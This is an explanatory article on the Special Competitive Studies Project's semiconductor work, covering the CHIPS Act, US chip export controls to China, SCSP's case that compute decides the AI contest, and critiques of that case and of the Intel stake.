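# The Special Competitive Studies Project on Semiconductors, the CHIPS Act and Chip Export Controls

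## SCSP, the chip industry and the two policies at issue

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit organisation in the Washington area that advises the United States on its technology competition with China. Eric Schmidt, who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, announced it on 5 October 2021 and chairs it. SCSP's work includes artificial intelligence (AI), wireless networks, biotechnology and defence, and since 2022 it has published reports and memos on semiconductors, or chips. Two federal policies matter most for that work. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 pays companies to make chips and do chip research in the United States. Export controls restrict what China can buy, especially advanced chips and the machines that make them.

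### From a federal commission to a private project

SCSP continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal commission that Schmidt also chaired. NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021, four days before Schmidt's announcement, and much of its staff moved to SCSP, according to Wikipedia's article *Special Competitive Studies Project*. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's president and chief executive. In a statement to senators, Bajraktari said that he and Schmidt founded SCSP at the urging of Henry Kissinger, who had led the similar Special Studies Project for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s.

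SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists a founding board drawn from national security and from both parties. Robert Work and Michèle Flournoy had held senior Pentagon posts, Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser, and Mac Thornberry had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. The Wikipedia article describes SCSP as a subsidiary of the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the family's private foundation. Schmidt chairs SCSP and his family presumably pays for a good part of its work, so it is easy to mistake his personal opinions for SCSP's positions.

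Most of SCSP's chip work comes from two staff teams, economy and platforms (its name for the technology group). Liza Tobin led the economy team that produced *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage* in November 2022. Its outside advisers were Robert Atkinson, Erik Brynjolfsson, DJ Nordquist and Matt Pottinger. A year later, *National Action Plan for United States Leadership in Advanced Compute & Microelectronics* (Maykish, Tobin and colleagues, 2023) drew on a longer list of outsiders, mostly engineers and chip specialists but also the historian Chris Miller.

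The proposals in these documents are SCSP's and should not be attributed to any particular board member or adviser. SCSP's staff wrote the parent report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (September 2022), after 26 panel meetings involving more than 225 experts, officials and academics, and they describe it as "not a consensus report". Maykish and colleagues likewise say that they reflect many but not all of their contributors' insights.

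### What NSCAI recommended on chips in 2021

SCSP inherited its staff and a chip policy from NSCAI. In its final report of March 2021, NSCAI called on the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics and to revive chip fabrication at home. A generation is one step to a finer production process, which has usually taken the industry two or three years. The commission wanted several domestic sources of state-of-the-art chips, so that the country would not go from depending on one foreign manufacturer to depending on one American one.

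To reach that goal, the commission asked Congress for money. Lincoln Network's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* highlights two requests: at least $15 billion in subsidies for several facilities, and a refundable tax credit worth 40 percent of what a company invests in making chips in the United States. A company gets the full amount of a refundable credit even if it owes less than that in tax.

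The commission was much more cautious about controls. In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), NSCAI argued that controls on AI algorithms would probably be ineffective because the algorithms were already widely available, and warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would substantially damage the American chip industry. It proposed controlling chokepoints instead, meaning technologies for which China depends on a few foreign suppliers. The main target was lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns. NSCAI proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for sales of high-end lithography machines to China, under which officials would refuse a sale unless the applicant persuaded them to allow it.

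NSCAI proposed that sellers of AI chips certify that a Chinese buyer would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to the Commerce Department every quarter. It did not propose a ban, though it conceded that such rules do not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. In October 2022 the US government went further and put controls on advanced chips as well as on chipmaking machines.

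### How a chip gets made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds electronic switches called transistors. Maykish and colleagues describe a leading-edge chip as having tens of billions of them, joined by roughly 60 miles of wiring, in a space the size of a quarter. Hardly any company does all the work of producing a chip. The work is split among several companies, usually in several countries, which makes both subsidies and export controls possible as policies.

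Chip production begins with design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia lay out the circuit using electronic design automation software. The United States is strongest at this stage, in both design firms and design software. Maykish and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $725 million to design a chip for the 2-nanometre process.

The design then goes to a fab, the factory that makes the chip. Many design firms own no fabs and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make their chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the most advanced foundry. The fab builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. One machine deposits a film of material, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a third projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. After the pattern has developed, an etching machine cuts away the material the coating leaves bare. The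 fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, and an error in any layer can ruin the chip.

Fabrication is where the geography worries SCSP most. In its 2022 report SCSP put Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 percent, and elsewhere in the same report it put Asia's share at 100 percent. China was not the source of the remainder. Its best foundry, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), stood about five years behind TSMC according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024). (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is Atkinson's own think tank, so this estimate comes from close to SCSP's circle.)

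The machines inside the fabs come from a different set of countries. Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, according to SemiWiki's summary of a congressional investigation: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to draw very fine lines. It also makes almost all of the older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes*. These use a longer wavelength and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A fab can make finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips. NSCAI wanted to keep both kinds of machine from China. EUV machines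 have stayed out, but immersion machines were still reaching Chinese chipmakers in 2026, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

In the last step, packaging, workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and mount each one in a case with its electrical connections. Taiwan and mainland China do most of this work. Packaging was once the low-cost part of the business, and it still is for ordinary chips. Advanced packaging, however, joins several chips, such as a processor and fast memory, so closely that they work almost as one. This raises performance without smaller transistors, so it matters both to American firms that are nearing the limits of shrinking them and to Chinese firms that cannot buy the machines to do so.

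### Leading-edge and legacy chips

The industry names its production processes in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and a smaller number means a newer process. The number once described the size of a real feature on the chip, but it is now closer to a product name. Leading-edge chips come from the newest process available and go into AI data centres and expensive phones. Legacy chips come from older processes and go into cars, household appliances, medical devices and many weapons.

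Definitions of a legacy chip vary. SCSP applies the term to chips from 28 to 180 nanometres. SemiWiki's summary of the congressional report has three classes: advanced (16/14 nanometres and below), foundational (from there up to 40) and legacy (above 40). A 28-nanometre chip is legacy under SCSP's definition but foundational in the summary, so figures for China's share of "legacy" production are hard to compare without knowing the range each one covers.

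Older, or foundational, chips make up most of the industry by volume. In testimony to a congressional advisory commission, Stewart (2025) cited a forecast that they would account for 70 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity from 2023 to 2027. Leading-edge chips sell for higher prices, but companies need more capital to start making them. Maykish and colleagues report that a fab for 2-nanometre chips could cost more than $30 billion, and few companies can raise that much without help.

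### The CHIPS Act as Congress passed it

The CHIPS Act provides $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, which the Commerce Department awards to companies that build or expand plants in the United States. The money can go to leading-edge and legacy fabs, packaging plants, and suppliers of materials and machines. The Act also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, less than the 40 percent NSCAI had asked for. On a $30 billion fab, if all the spending qualified, the credit would be worth $7.5 billion at 25 percent and $12 billion at 40 percent. But NSCAI had asked for only $15 billion in direct subsidies, much less than Congress provided.

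A further $11 billion went to research and development. Part of it was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), which was to be a shared hub where companies, universities and government laboratories could develop new chip technology. Another part was for the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program, which supports the joining techniques described above. The statute left open a lot about what the NSTC would do and how it would spend its money, and SCSP focused much of its advice on those questions.

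### How an export control works

Under an export control, a company must apply for a licence before it sends a listed item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the rules, can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on several things, including the product, the buyer and the use. The Commerce Control List names goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, often by technical threshold. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people whose activities it judges contrary to American security or foreign policy, and selling to them requires a licence even for many items that others can buy freely. BIS can also restrict a use, such as work on supercomputers, whoever the buyer is. The Entity List has a weakness. As the Congressional Research Service's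 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains, the list covers only the firms and subsidiaries that BIS has named, so an unlisted affiliate can go on buying.

Few advanced chips are shipped from the United States, so controls that covered only goods leaving American ports would do little to restrict them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American controls to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

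Suppose that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs a phone chip in Shenzhen and has TSMC make it in Taiwan. TSMC needs a licence from Washington to deliver the chips to China, even though they never pass through the United States. Huawei is on the Entity List, and in 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover chips that any firm makes for Huawei with American tools. TSMC's fab uses such tools, etching the chips on machines from Lam Research and inspecting them on machines from KLA. If TSMC ships without a licence, it risks American penalties, and it can hardly run its fabs without American machines and spare parts.

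The rule works because foundries need American tools, and it would weaken if foundries could equip themselves elsewhere. It also depends on the foundry knowing who its customer is. A buyer that orders through an unlisted company without revealing itself may get its chips, and American law limits the seller's liability for an end use it did not know about, as the Congressional Research Service notes. BIS extended the rule to more chips and to chipmaking machines in 2024. Washington has mainly negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make some of the most important machines, much as NSCAI had advised.

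### SCSP's main publications on chips

- 12 September 2022: *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, the general report, which treats microelectronics as one of three technology "battlegrounds" beside AI and 5G networks.
- November 2022: *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*, the economy panel's report, with proposals on chip investment and on new export control arrangements with allies.
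- November 2023: the *National Action Plan* by Maykish and colleagues, on research and new forms of computing. It leaves the building of fabs and export controls largely aside.
- 2024: *Bits, Bytes, and Bottlenecks*, a newsletter article on data centres.
- January 2025: SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), a comparison of the United States and China that updates one from 2022. The chapter on chips, SCSP's *Semiconductors* (2025), puts the United States in the lead.
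- January 2025: memos to the incoming Trump administration, among them SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Future Tech Transition*, which counts advanced compute (computing power) and microelectronics among the foundational technologies.
- February 2025: testimony by Lin (2025), of SCSP's staff, to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.
- 5 March 2025: a microelectronics episode of the podcast SCSP's *Memos to the President*, with Martijn Rasser and Brady Helwig.
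- Undated, after the January 2025 comparison: the Tech Scorecard, in which SCSP turns its earlier comparisons into a repeatable method.

Searches turn up no SCSP comment on the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration issued in July 2025.

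## Why SCSP holds that chips decide the contest with China

SCSP puts chips near the centre of the rivalry with China because it believes that computing power sets the pace of AI, and that AI will set the pace of science, industry and war. It makes this case in pieces, across several documents from 2022 and 2023. Put together, the pieces come to five premises:

1. Growth in compute has driven the progress of AI. Schmidt and Bajraktari write this in the letter that opens SCSP's *National Action Plan* (2023).
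2. The country that leads in AI and compute will lead in other fields too. In the same plan, Maykish and colleagues expect the nation that first deploys new forms of computing at scale to gain an "inside track" in all of science and technology.
3. The contest has a deadline. In a summary of its 2022 report, SCSP gave the United States until 2025 to lay the foundation and until 2030 to win.
4. Losing would leave the country dependent on China, with a smaller industrial base and a weaker military. The fullest account is SCSP's *A Contested Future*, the introduction to the 2022 report.
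5. Markets alone will not prevent this. In SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda*, the staff call for "targeted government intervention" where the market falls short.

Chips play two roles in this argument. They supply the compute in the first two premises, and in the fourth they are a product that China might one day be able to cut off. The second role does not depend on AI. A country that cannot get chips for its cars and missiles is in trouble no matter who has the best AI model, so objections to the AI premises do not weaken that part of the case.

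### Positional advantage and the three battlegrounds

SCSP often describes its goal as "positional advantage", an idea from business strategy. In the early 1980s a group of management writers brought economics into the study of how companies compete. Mintzberg and colleagues call them the "positioning school" in their textbook *Strategy Safari*. On this view, a firm studies its market and rivals, chooses a position that others will find hard to take, and organises itself to reach it. SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) applies the same method to countries.

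SCSP uses 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, to illustrate how a country can have plenty of talent and money and still lack a position in a key technology. The United States had the leading internet companies, but no American firm built complete 5G networks abroad, while Huawei and ZTE of China held almost 40 percent of the world market for telecoms equipment. SCSP calls 5G one of three "battlegrounds", in which chips are the hardware, 5G the network and AI the software. It judged at the time that China led in 5G and that chips and AI were contested. It expected the contest over chips to move in America's favour, partly because of the new export controls.

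The comparison with business is imperfect because firms that sell the same product take customers from each other, whereas two countries can both get richer from the same technology. The economist Paul Krugman raised this objection to the general idea of national competitiveness in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994. The objection is weaker for chips than for most goods, because a government can withhold them in a crisis and because military strength is relative. But SCSP still has to show how a particular technology gives a rival leverage, which market share alone does not establish.

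In the method for its Tech Scorecard, SCSP now separates technologies in which the first country to dominate gains a lasting advantage from those that a country needs to develop and make at home. It puts chips in the second group, which is a reason to build fabs but not obviously a reason to race for dominance.

### Whether compute still drives AI

The first premise is right about the past, though SCSP's explanation is slightly wrong. Its 2023 plan ties AI progress to Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, and warns that progress is at risk as Moore's Law slows. But Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. That is 16- to 25-fold over two years, compared with twofold from Moore's Law. Much of the difference came from companies using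 more chips and running them for longer. The number of chips a country can make or buy therefore matters more than the plan suggests, and the new kinds of computing the plan recommends have so far mattered less.

Cheaper training is the obvious challenge to the premise that chips decide the contest. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less capable to comply with American export rules. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, but it was still very low for a model that competed with the best American ones.

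By late 2026 Chinese labs were especially strong in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for such models. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a Stanford study's finding that China had nearly erased the American lead in AI while investing less.

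There is also good evidence that Chinese labs are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry are one reason Chinese developers pursue other kinds of progress.

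These findings are compatible, because a lab that is short of chips works hard on efficiency, and a lab with plenty of chips can adopt the same methods and train a bigger model. The lab with more chips seems to end up some months ahead. In AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute puts China's frontier models about seven months behind. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. So compute still matters at the frontier, but the US advantage in compute has not kept China far behind. Whether a lead of several months matters much depends on the second premise.

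### Whether a lead in AI carries over to other fields

Compute and AI clearly help other fields. SCSP's examples for compute include forecasting extreme weather, managing nuclear weapons stockpiles and developing drugs. The dispute is over whether the country with the best AI also gets most of the benefit.

Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, took the strongest view at the same hearing as Mahmood. He argued that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century, and that compute is the most important input. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, takes a narrower view. It treats the contest between the United States and China as a race that the first to finish wins, but argues that other countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building frontier models.

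Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that there is no single finish line even for the United States and China, and that the two are on different paths to AI leadership. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes one Chinese path, in which cheap open models spread through the country's factories, logistics networks and robots and strengthen an industrial base that is already dominant. Better benchmark scores elsewhere would not easily offset that. Price also matters abroad. African developers choose models on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency, according to Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026).

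SCSP has moved some way towards these critics. In October 2026 it released a report called *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. A sponsored article, NewsUSA's *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, summarises an SCSP memo as arguing that technological leadership matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI. This is partly a change of emphasis, since SCSP had already written in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* that breakthroughs need practical use at scale. But it weakens the second premise as SCSP first put it, because the country with the best AI no longer gets the rest automatically. Chips still matter, since running a model for millions of users also takes a lot of compute.

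### The 2025 and 2030 deadlines

SCSP had several reasons for its timetable. In *A Contested Future*, it predicted that China's window of opportunity would close around the end of the decade as its population aged and its economy weakened, and that its leaders might take more risks before then, including over Taiwan. It also expected companies and countries to decide in those years which technology platforms would dominate. SCSP chose 2025 in large part because a new presidential term would begin that year and Congress had one full legislative cycle before it. Beijing had chosen 2030 as its own target for AI leadership. SCSP's David Lin observes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that this plan comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject.

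These are decent reasons to hurry, but none of them shows that a country could not recover after 2030. The argument about China's decline could even favour patience, because if China's position weakens after 2030, the United States gains by avoiding disaster until then. In its *Vision for Competitiveness* of May 2024, SCSP acknowledged that China's slowdown had delayed, possibly forever, its hope of becoming the world's largest economy. It added that the slowdown could make China more aggressive, which is probably the better argument for urgency.

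SCSP kept the later date after 2025 had passed, and in October 2026 its home page still called the years to 2030 "the critical window". One of its 2026 newsletters, listed in SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026), is titled "America is Still Winning the Quantum Race. Barely." No known SCSP statement addresses whether the United States met the 2025 goal. That date was always awkward for chips because a large fab takes several years to build, so a company that broke ground after the CHIPS Act could barely have started production by then. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses a longer horizon, with hypothetical winning and losing outcomes in 2035.

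### What losing would mean, and the case against a race

In the defeat that SCSP describes in *A Contested Future*, China captures trillions of dollars from new technologies, and its companies replace American ones in cloud services, social media and internet search. Allies that rely on Chinese technology drift towards Beijing. China annexes Taiwan, then cuts off rare earth minerals and leading-edge chips, which cripples the American military and causes a depression. SCSP calls a losing scenario plausible and adds that even part of it would be bad.

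The scenario combines two different defeats. In one, Chinese firms slowly outcompete American firms, and in the other, China takes Taiwan and the United States loses most of its supply of advanced chips almost at once. A lead in AI research would do little about the second, which calls for deterrence or fabs outside Taiwan. In *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, SCSP also noted that the bomber and missile "gaps" Americans feared during the Cold War proved false, and warned that a wrong diagnosis can divert scarce resources.

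Other critics think the language of a race does harm in itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that this language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that prospect makes the race attractive but also gives a rival a strong reason to attack before anyone builds it.

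Some of SCSP's wording is open to this criticism. The 2024 *Vision* refers to an "existential competition" and describes constant attention to the risks of escalation as counterproductive. But SCSP's 2022 agenda included rules for the riskiest uses of AI and continued dialogue with China to prevent miscalculation.

The usual reply is that China will take the lead if the United States holds back. Hedlin makes this argument on safety grounds, saying that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will leave the field to Chinese models. This is a good answer to anyone who wants America to stop alone, but a weaker one to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who want the two sides to cooperate. The main question for cooperation is whether each government could check that the other was keeping its word, and a faster American programme does not settle that.

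### Why SCSP wants the state to act

The fifth premise is strongest for fabs. American companies moved production to Asia because it was cheaper and let them concentrate on more profitable work. This made sense for each company, and none had to bear the full harm to the country of losing its supply. SCSP says Chinese subsidies and theft of technology then put the firms that remained at a disadvantage.

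SCSP did not expect investors to fix this. It cited figures showing that about 75 percent of venture capital for American startups in 2019 went to software and to consumer and business products, and less than 10 percent to areas such as telecoms, computer hardware and energy. Venture funds usually run for about ten years, which is often too short for work in those areas. Federal research spending had also fallen, from 1.86 percent of national income in 1964 to 0.62 percent in 2018.

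The venture capital figures are out of date. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital investment, largely for data centres, so private money for compute is no longer scarce. But those companies want the best chips at the best price, and have little reason to pay extra for American ones. The premise therefore still holds for where chips are made, but looks doubtful for compute in general. Even if the American government is willing to act, that may not be enough. Rhodium Group argues that no single Western market can match the pull of China's, and that allies would have to pool their demand and production. SCSP also counts on allies, which it estimates nearly double research spending on the American side.

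### Schmidt's own views and investments

Schmidt's personal estimates of the American lead in AI have changed quickly. In May 2024 he told Bloomberg that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. In December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

His largest departure from SCSP's language is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three advise against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, arguing that China would see it as a threat and might steal its results or sabotage it. They expect instead a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because the others could disable its project. This is hard to reconcile with a contest that one side wins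 by 2030. On chips, however, the paper is close to SCSP. It recommends that the United States make AI chips at home, in case of a crisis over Taiwan, and keep track of where advanced chips go.

In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to use. SCSP's report on the "diffusion race" came out more than a year later.

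Schmidt also has money at stake. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired NSCAI. Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal ethics office, called this a conflict of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had complied with all the rules. The concern also applies to SCSP, because government support for AI and compute could raise the value of such holdings. His interest became more direct in 2025, when he co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which develops power and sites for data centres.

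None of this makes the five premises false, and outsiders can check the evidence for most of them. It matters more for SCSP's ratings of who is ahead, which depend partly on the judgement of its staff and the experts they consult. SCSP admits that this makes the Tech Scorecard somewhat subjective. The British government's estimate is a safer guide to how far China trails.

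## Making and inventing chips in the United States

SCSP wants to bring chip fabs back to the United States, so that a war or blockade in Asia could not cut off the country's supply. It also wants the American chip industry to lead in whatever follows the shrinking of transistors, which has been the main way of improving chips for decades. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other. A TSMC fab in Arizona adds to American supply even though engineers in Taiwan developed its process. If an American laboratory invents a new kind of chip but Asian companies make it in Asia, as largely happened with existing chips, the invention does not add to American supply.

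SCSP argued for fabs in its November 2022 economy report. In the *National Action Plan* a year later, Maykish and colleagues focus on new technology and discuss fabs only in an appendix, where they write that the CHIPS Act "must restore some advanced semiconductor fabrication" to the United States. This is probably partly because Congress had already approved the money for fabs, while the research programmes were still taking shape.

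### The case for domestic fabs

In the 2022 report, SCSP argued that the United States depends on a handful of East Asian companies for essential parts. It cited an estimate that chip shortages cut U.S. economic output by about 1 percent in 2021, and a Pentagon figure that about 98 percent of the chips the Defense Department uses are produced, assembled, tested or packaged in East Asia.

Both figures are worrying, but neither is mainly a reason to build leading-edge fabs. The 2021 shortage hit carmakers especially hard, and cars mostly use older chips. The Pentagon figure includes any chip made in Texas but packaged in Taiwan, so new American fabs would hardly change it unless packaging plants were built too. Maykish and colleagues put North America's share of advanced packaging capacity at just 3 percent.

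SCSP also wrote that the United States had lost 70 percent of its chip manufacturing capacity over three decades, a figure it took from ITIF's *Going, Going, Gone?* (2021). According to ITIF's summary of that report (2021), the figure is based on the American share of world production, which fell from 37 to 12 percent. This is a 68 percent fall in share, not in capacity.

The United States probably makes more chips than it did in 1990, although its share of world capacity fell from 37 to 12 percent because other countries added far more. American capacity would have stayed level if world capacity had grown about 3.1-fold (37 divided by 12). World capacity very likely grew by more than that, since world chip sales increased more than eightfold between 1990 and 2020. In the decade before the CHIPS Act, American capacity grew by 11 percent, according to SIA (2024), the industry's trade association.

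This weakens SCSP's rhetoric more than its argument. A falling American share is a security problem only if production grew in places China could cut off, and for leading-edge chips it did. The difference between capacity and share also matters for judging success. SIA projects that American capacity will roughly triple between 2022 and 2032. But ITIF (2025) estimates that even if companies build everything they have announced, the American share of world production might reach only about 14 percent by 2032, because other countries are building too. The American share of the most advanced chips is the better measure of what SCSP wants, and it could reach nearly 30 percent.

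### Subsidies, picking winners and Intel

A common objection to industrial subsidies is that officials are bad at choosing companies. ITIF (2021), usually an ally of SCSP on industrial policy, says that government generally cannot know enough to target particular firms and should help broad sectors instead. SCSP answered this objection in 2022 by proposing a Semiconductor Industry Investment Fund, a fund of funds through which the government would put money into private and regional investment funds. The managers of those funds would choose the companies and answer to private investors, which SCSP wrote in a footnote would avoid "picking winners".

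That is a decent answer for startups and suppliers, but it does not help much with leading-edge fabs. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at or near the leading edge, so a government that wants such fabs has to pay at least one of those companies.

The other objection is cost. Fortune (2025) quotes an estimate by Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, that Intel alone needed about $40 billion to be competitive, roughly the total of the CHIPS Act's capital grants. SCSP replies that public money attracts private money. It cites In-Q-Tel, a venture fund for American intelligence agencies, which estimates that each public dollar brings in about $18 of private investment. But some of the startups it funds would have raised money anyway, and a fab is a very different investment from a startup.

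Companies have announced large investments in US chipmaking since 2022, but it is hard to say how much of this federal grants caused. ITIF counts $450 billion of announced private investment in chips and electronics, including 17 new fabs. GAO, the audit arm of Congress, reports in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that the Commerce Department has awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies. That makes about $14 of announced investment for every dollar of grants, not counting tax credits. But TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in March 2025 without a new grant, under the threat of tariffs. *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level* (Crane, 2026) attributes the investment wave in Texas to AI and national security.

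TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and Intel started making chips there in 2025 with its 18A process, which is roughly comparable to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Maykish and colleagues had predicted that the world's most advanced processes might be running in the United States by mid-decade, and Intel's fab shows they were more or less right. In early December 2026 Trump broke ground on an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, as the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) records.

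The tax law of July 2025 raised the credit for investment in chip plants from 25 to 35 percent, close to the 40 percent NSCAI wanted, but only for plants where construction begins by 31 December 2026. The increase could save a company building a $30 billion fab another $3 billion.

In August 2025 the federal government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. According to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025), the money came from grants the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the deal as a proactive investment rather than a bailout. Some lawyers doubted that the CHIPS Act allowed the deal, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Intel warned investors of possible litigation.

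The government's stake in Intel has done extremely well as an investment so far, with GAO valuing the shares at about $44.6 billion in July 2026. The deal looks much weaker as a way of getting fabs built, because Commerce gave up most of its leverage over Intel's projects. Under the original awards, Intel had to reach construction and production milestones to get its money. The amended agreement dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached and counted all six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it already had. By April 2026, Intel had received that full amount, about 60 percent of everything Commerce had paid out to manufacturers.

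A search found no SCSP comment on the Intel stake. The deal is very different from the fund SCSP proposed in 2022, because politicians chose the company and negotiated the terms.

The US government has also shifted from subsidising foundries to supporting a broad range of technology for AI computing, according to *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026). Of the nine manufacturing projects that the Commerce Department added between August 2025 and July 2026, seven make materials, including rare earth magnets.

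### Moonshots for computing after Moore's Law

Transistors are now so small that shrinking them further is slow and expensive, and Maykish and colleagues report that research and development costs have risen about tenfold since 2011. New chip technologies also usually take 10 to 20 years to reach the market. In its 2023 plan, SCSP therefore wanted the government to fund a few very ambitious projects, which it called moonshots, each with a full-time manager.

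The boldest goal was a fault-tolerant quantum computer with one million qubits by 2028. A qubit can hold a combination of 0 and 1, which lets a quantum computer solve some problems, such as simulating molecules, far faster than an ordinary one. Qubits make frequent errors, so a fault-tolerant machine uses many of them to protect each unit of information. In October 2023, a few weeks before the plan came out, the American company Atom Computing announced a machine with 1,180 qubits, so SCSP was asking for about 850 times as many within five years. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM scheduled its first large fault-tolerant machine, with 200 error-corrected qubits, for 2029. SCSP's date therefore looks much too early.

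The government has put serious money into the field all the same. GAO counts nine preliminary quantum awards worth about $2 billion in total. In November 2026 Atom Computing itself received a final award of up to $100 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026). (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of Commerce that runs the CHIPS programmes.)

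Another moonshot was to cut the energy that computing uses by a factor of 1,000 within ten years, and by a factor of a million by 2040. The ten-year goal requires efficiency to double every year. Before progress slowed in the mid-2000s, it doubled about every year and a half. Maykish and colleagues put particular hope in reversible computing, which recovers energy that an ordinary chip loses as heat. But the benchmark they suggest for it in an endnote is a 20-fold improvement over conventional chips within ten years, and the plan does not show where the remaining factor of 50 would come from.

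The goal for superconducting electronics was more modest and easier to check. SCSP wanted a commercial-scale production line in the United States by 2030 and 1,000 engineers trained in the field. Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, which makes them fast and very efficient, but most work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. Because one refrigeration unit can cost several million dollars, SCSP also proposed a shared cooling service for startups.

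A national goal for superconductors is a bet on a particular technology, so the worry about picking winners applies here too. SCSP spread the risk over several technologies and wanted a research centre that could take risks and accept failures.

### The NSTC and the end of Natcast

That centre was to be the NSTC. SCSP wanted it to work like DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which hires programme managers for a few years and gives them wide freedom to start and close projects. Maykish and colleagues asked for a strong central hub, an independent technical staff and protection from outside pressure on its research agenda.

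They also wanted the NSTC to have a $500 million investment fund for young companies. It would run for 20 years, twice as long as most venture funds, and reinvest its profits. An endnote to SCSP's 2023 plan cites an estimate that a chip startup needs about $23 million to reach scale. At that amount, the fund could pay for about 21 companies by itself. But SCSP's 2022 report said that hardware startups often need hundreds of millions, in which case it could pay for two or three. Either way, it would need private investors alongside it.

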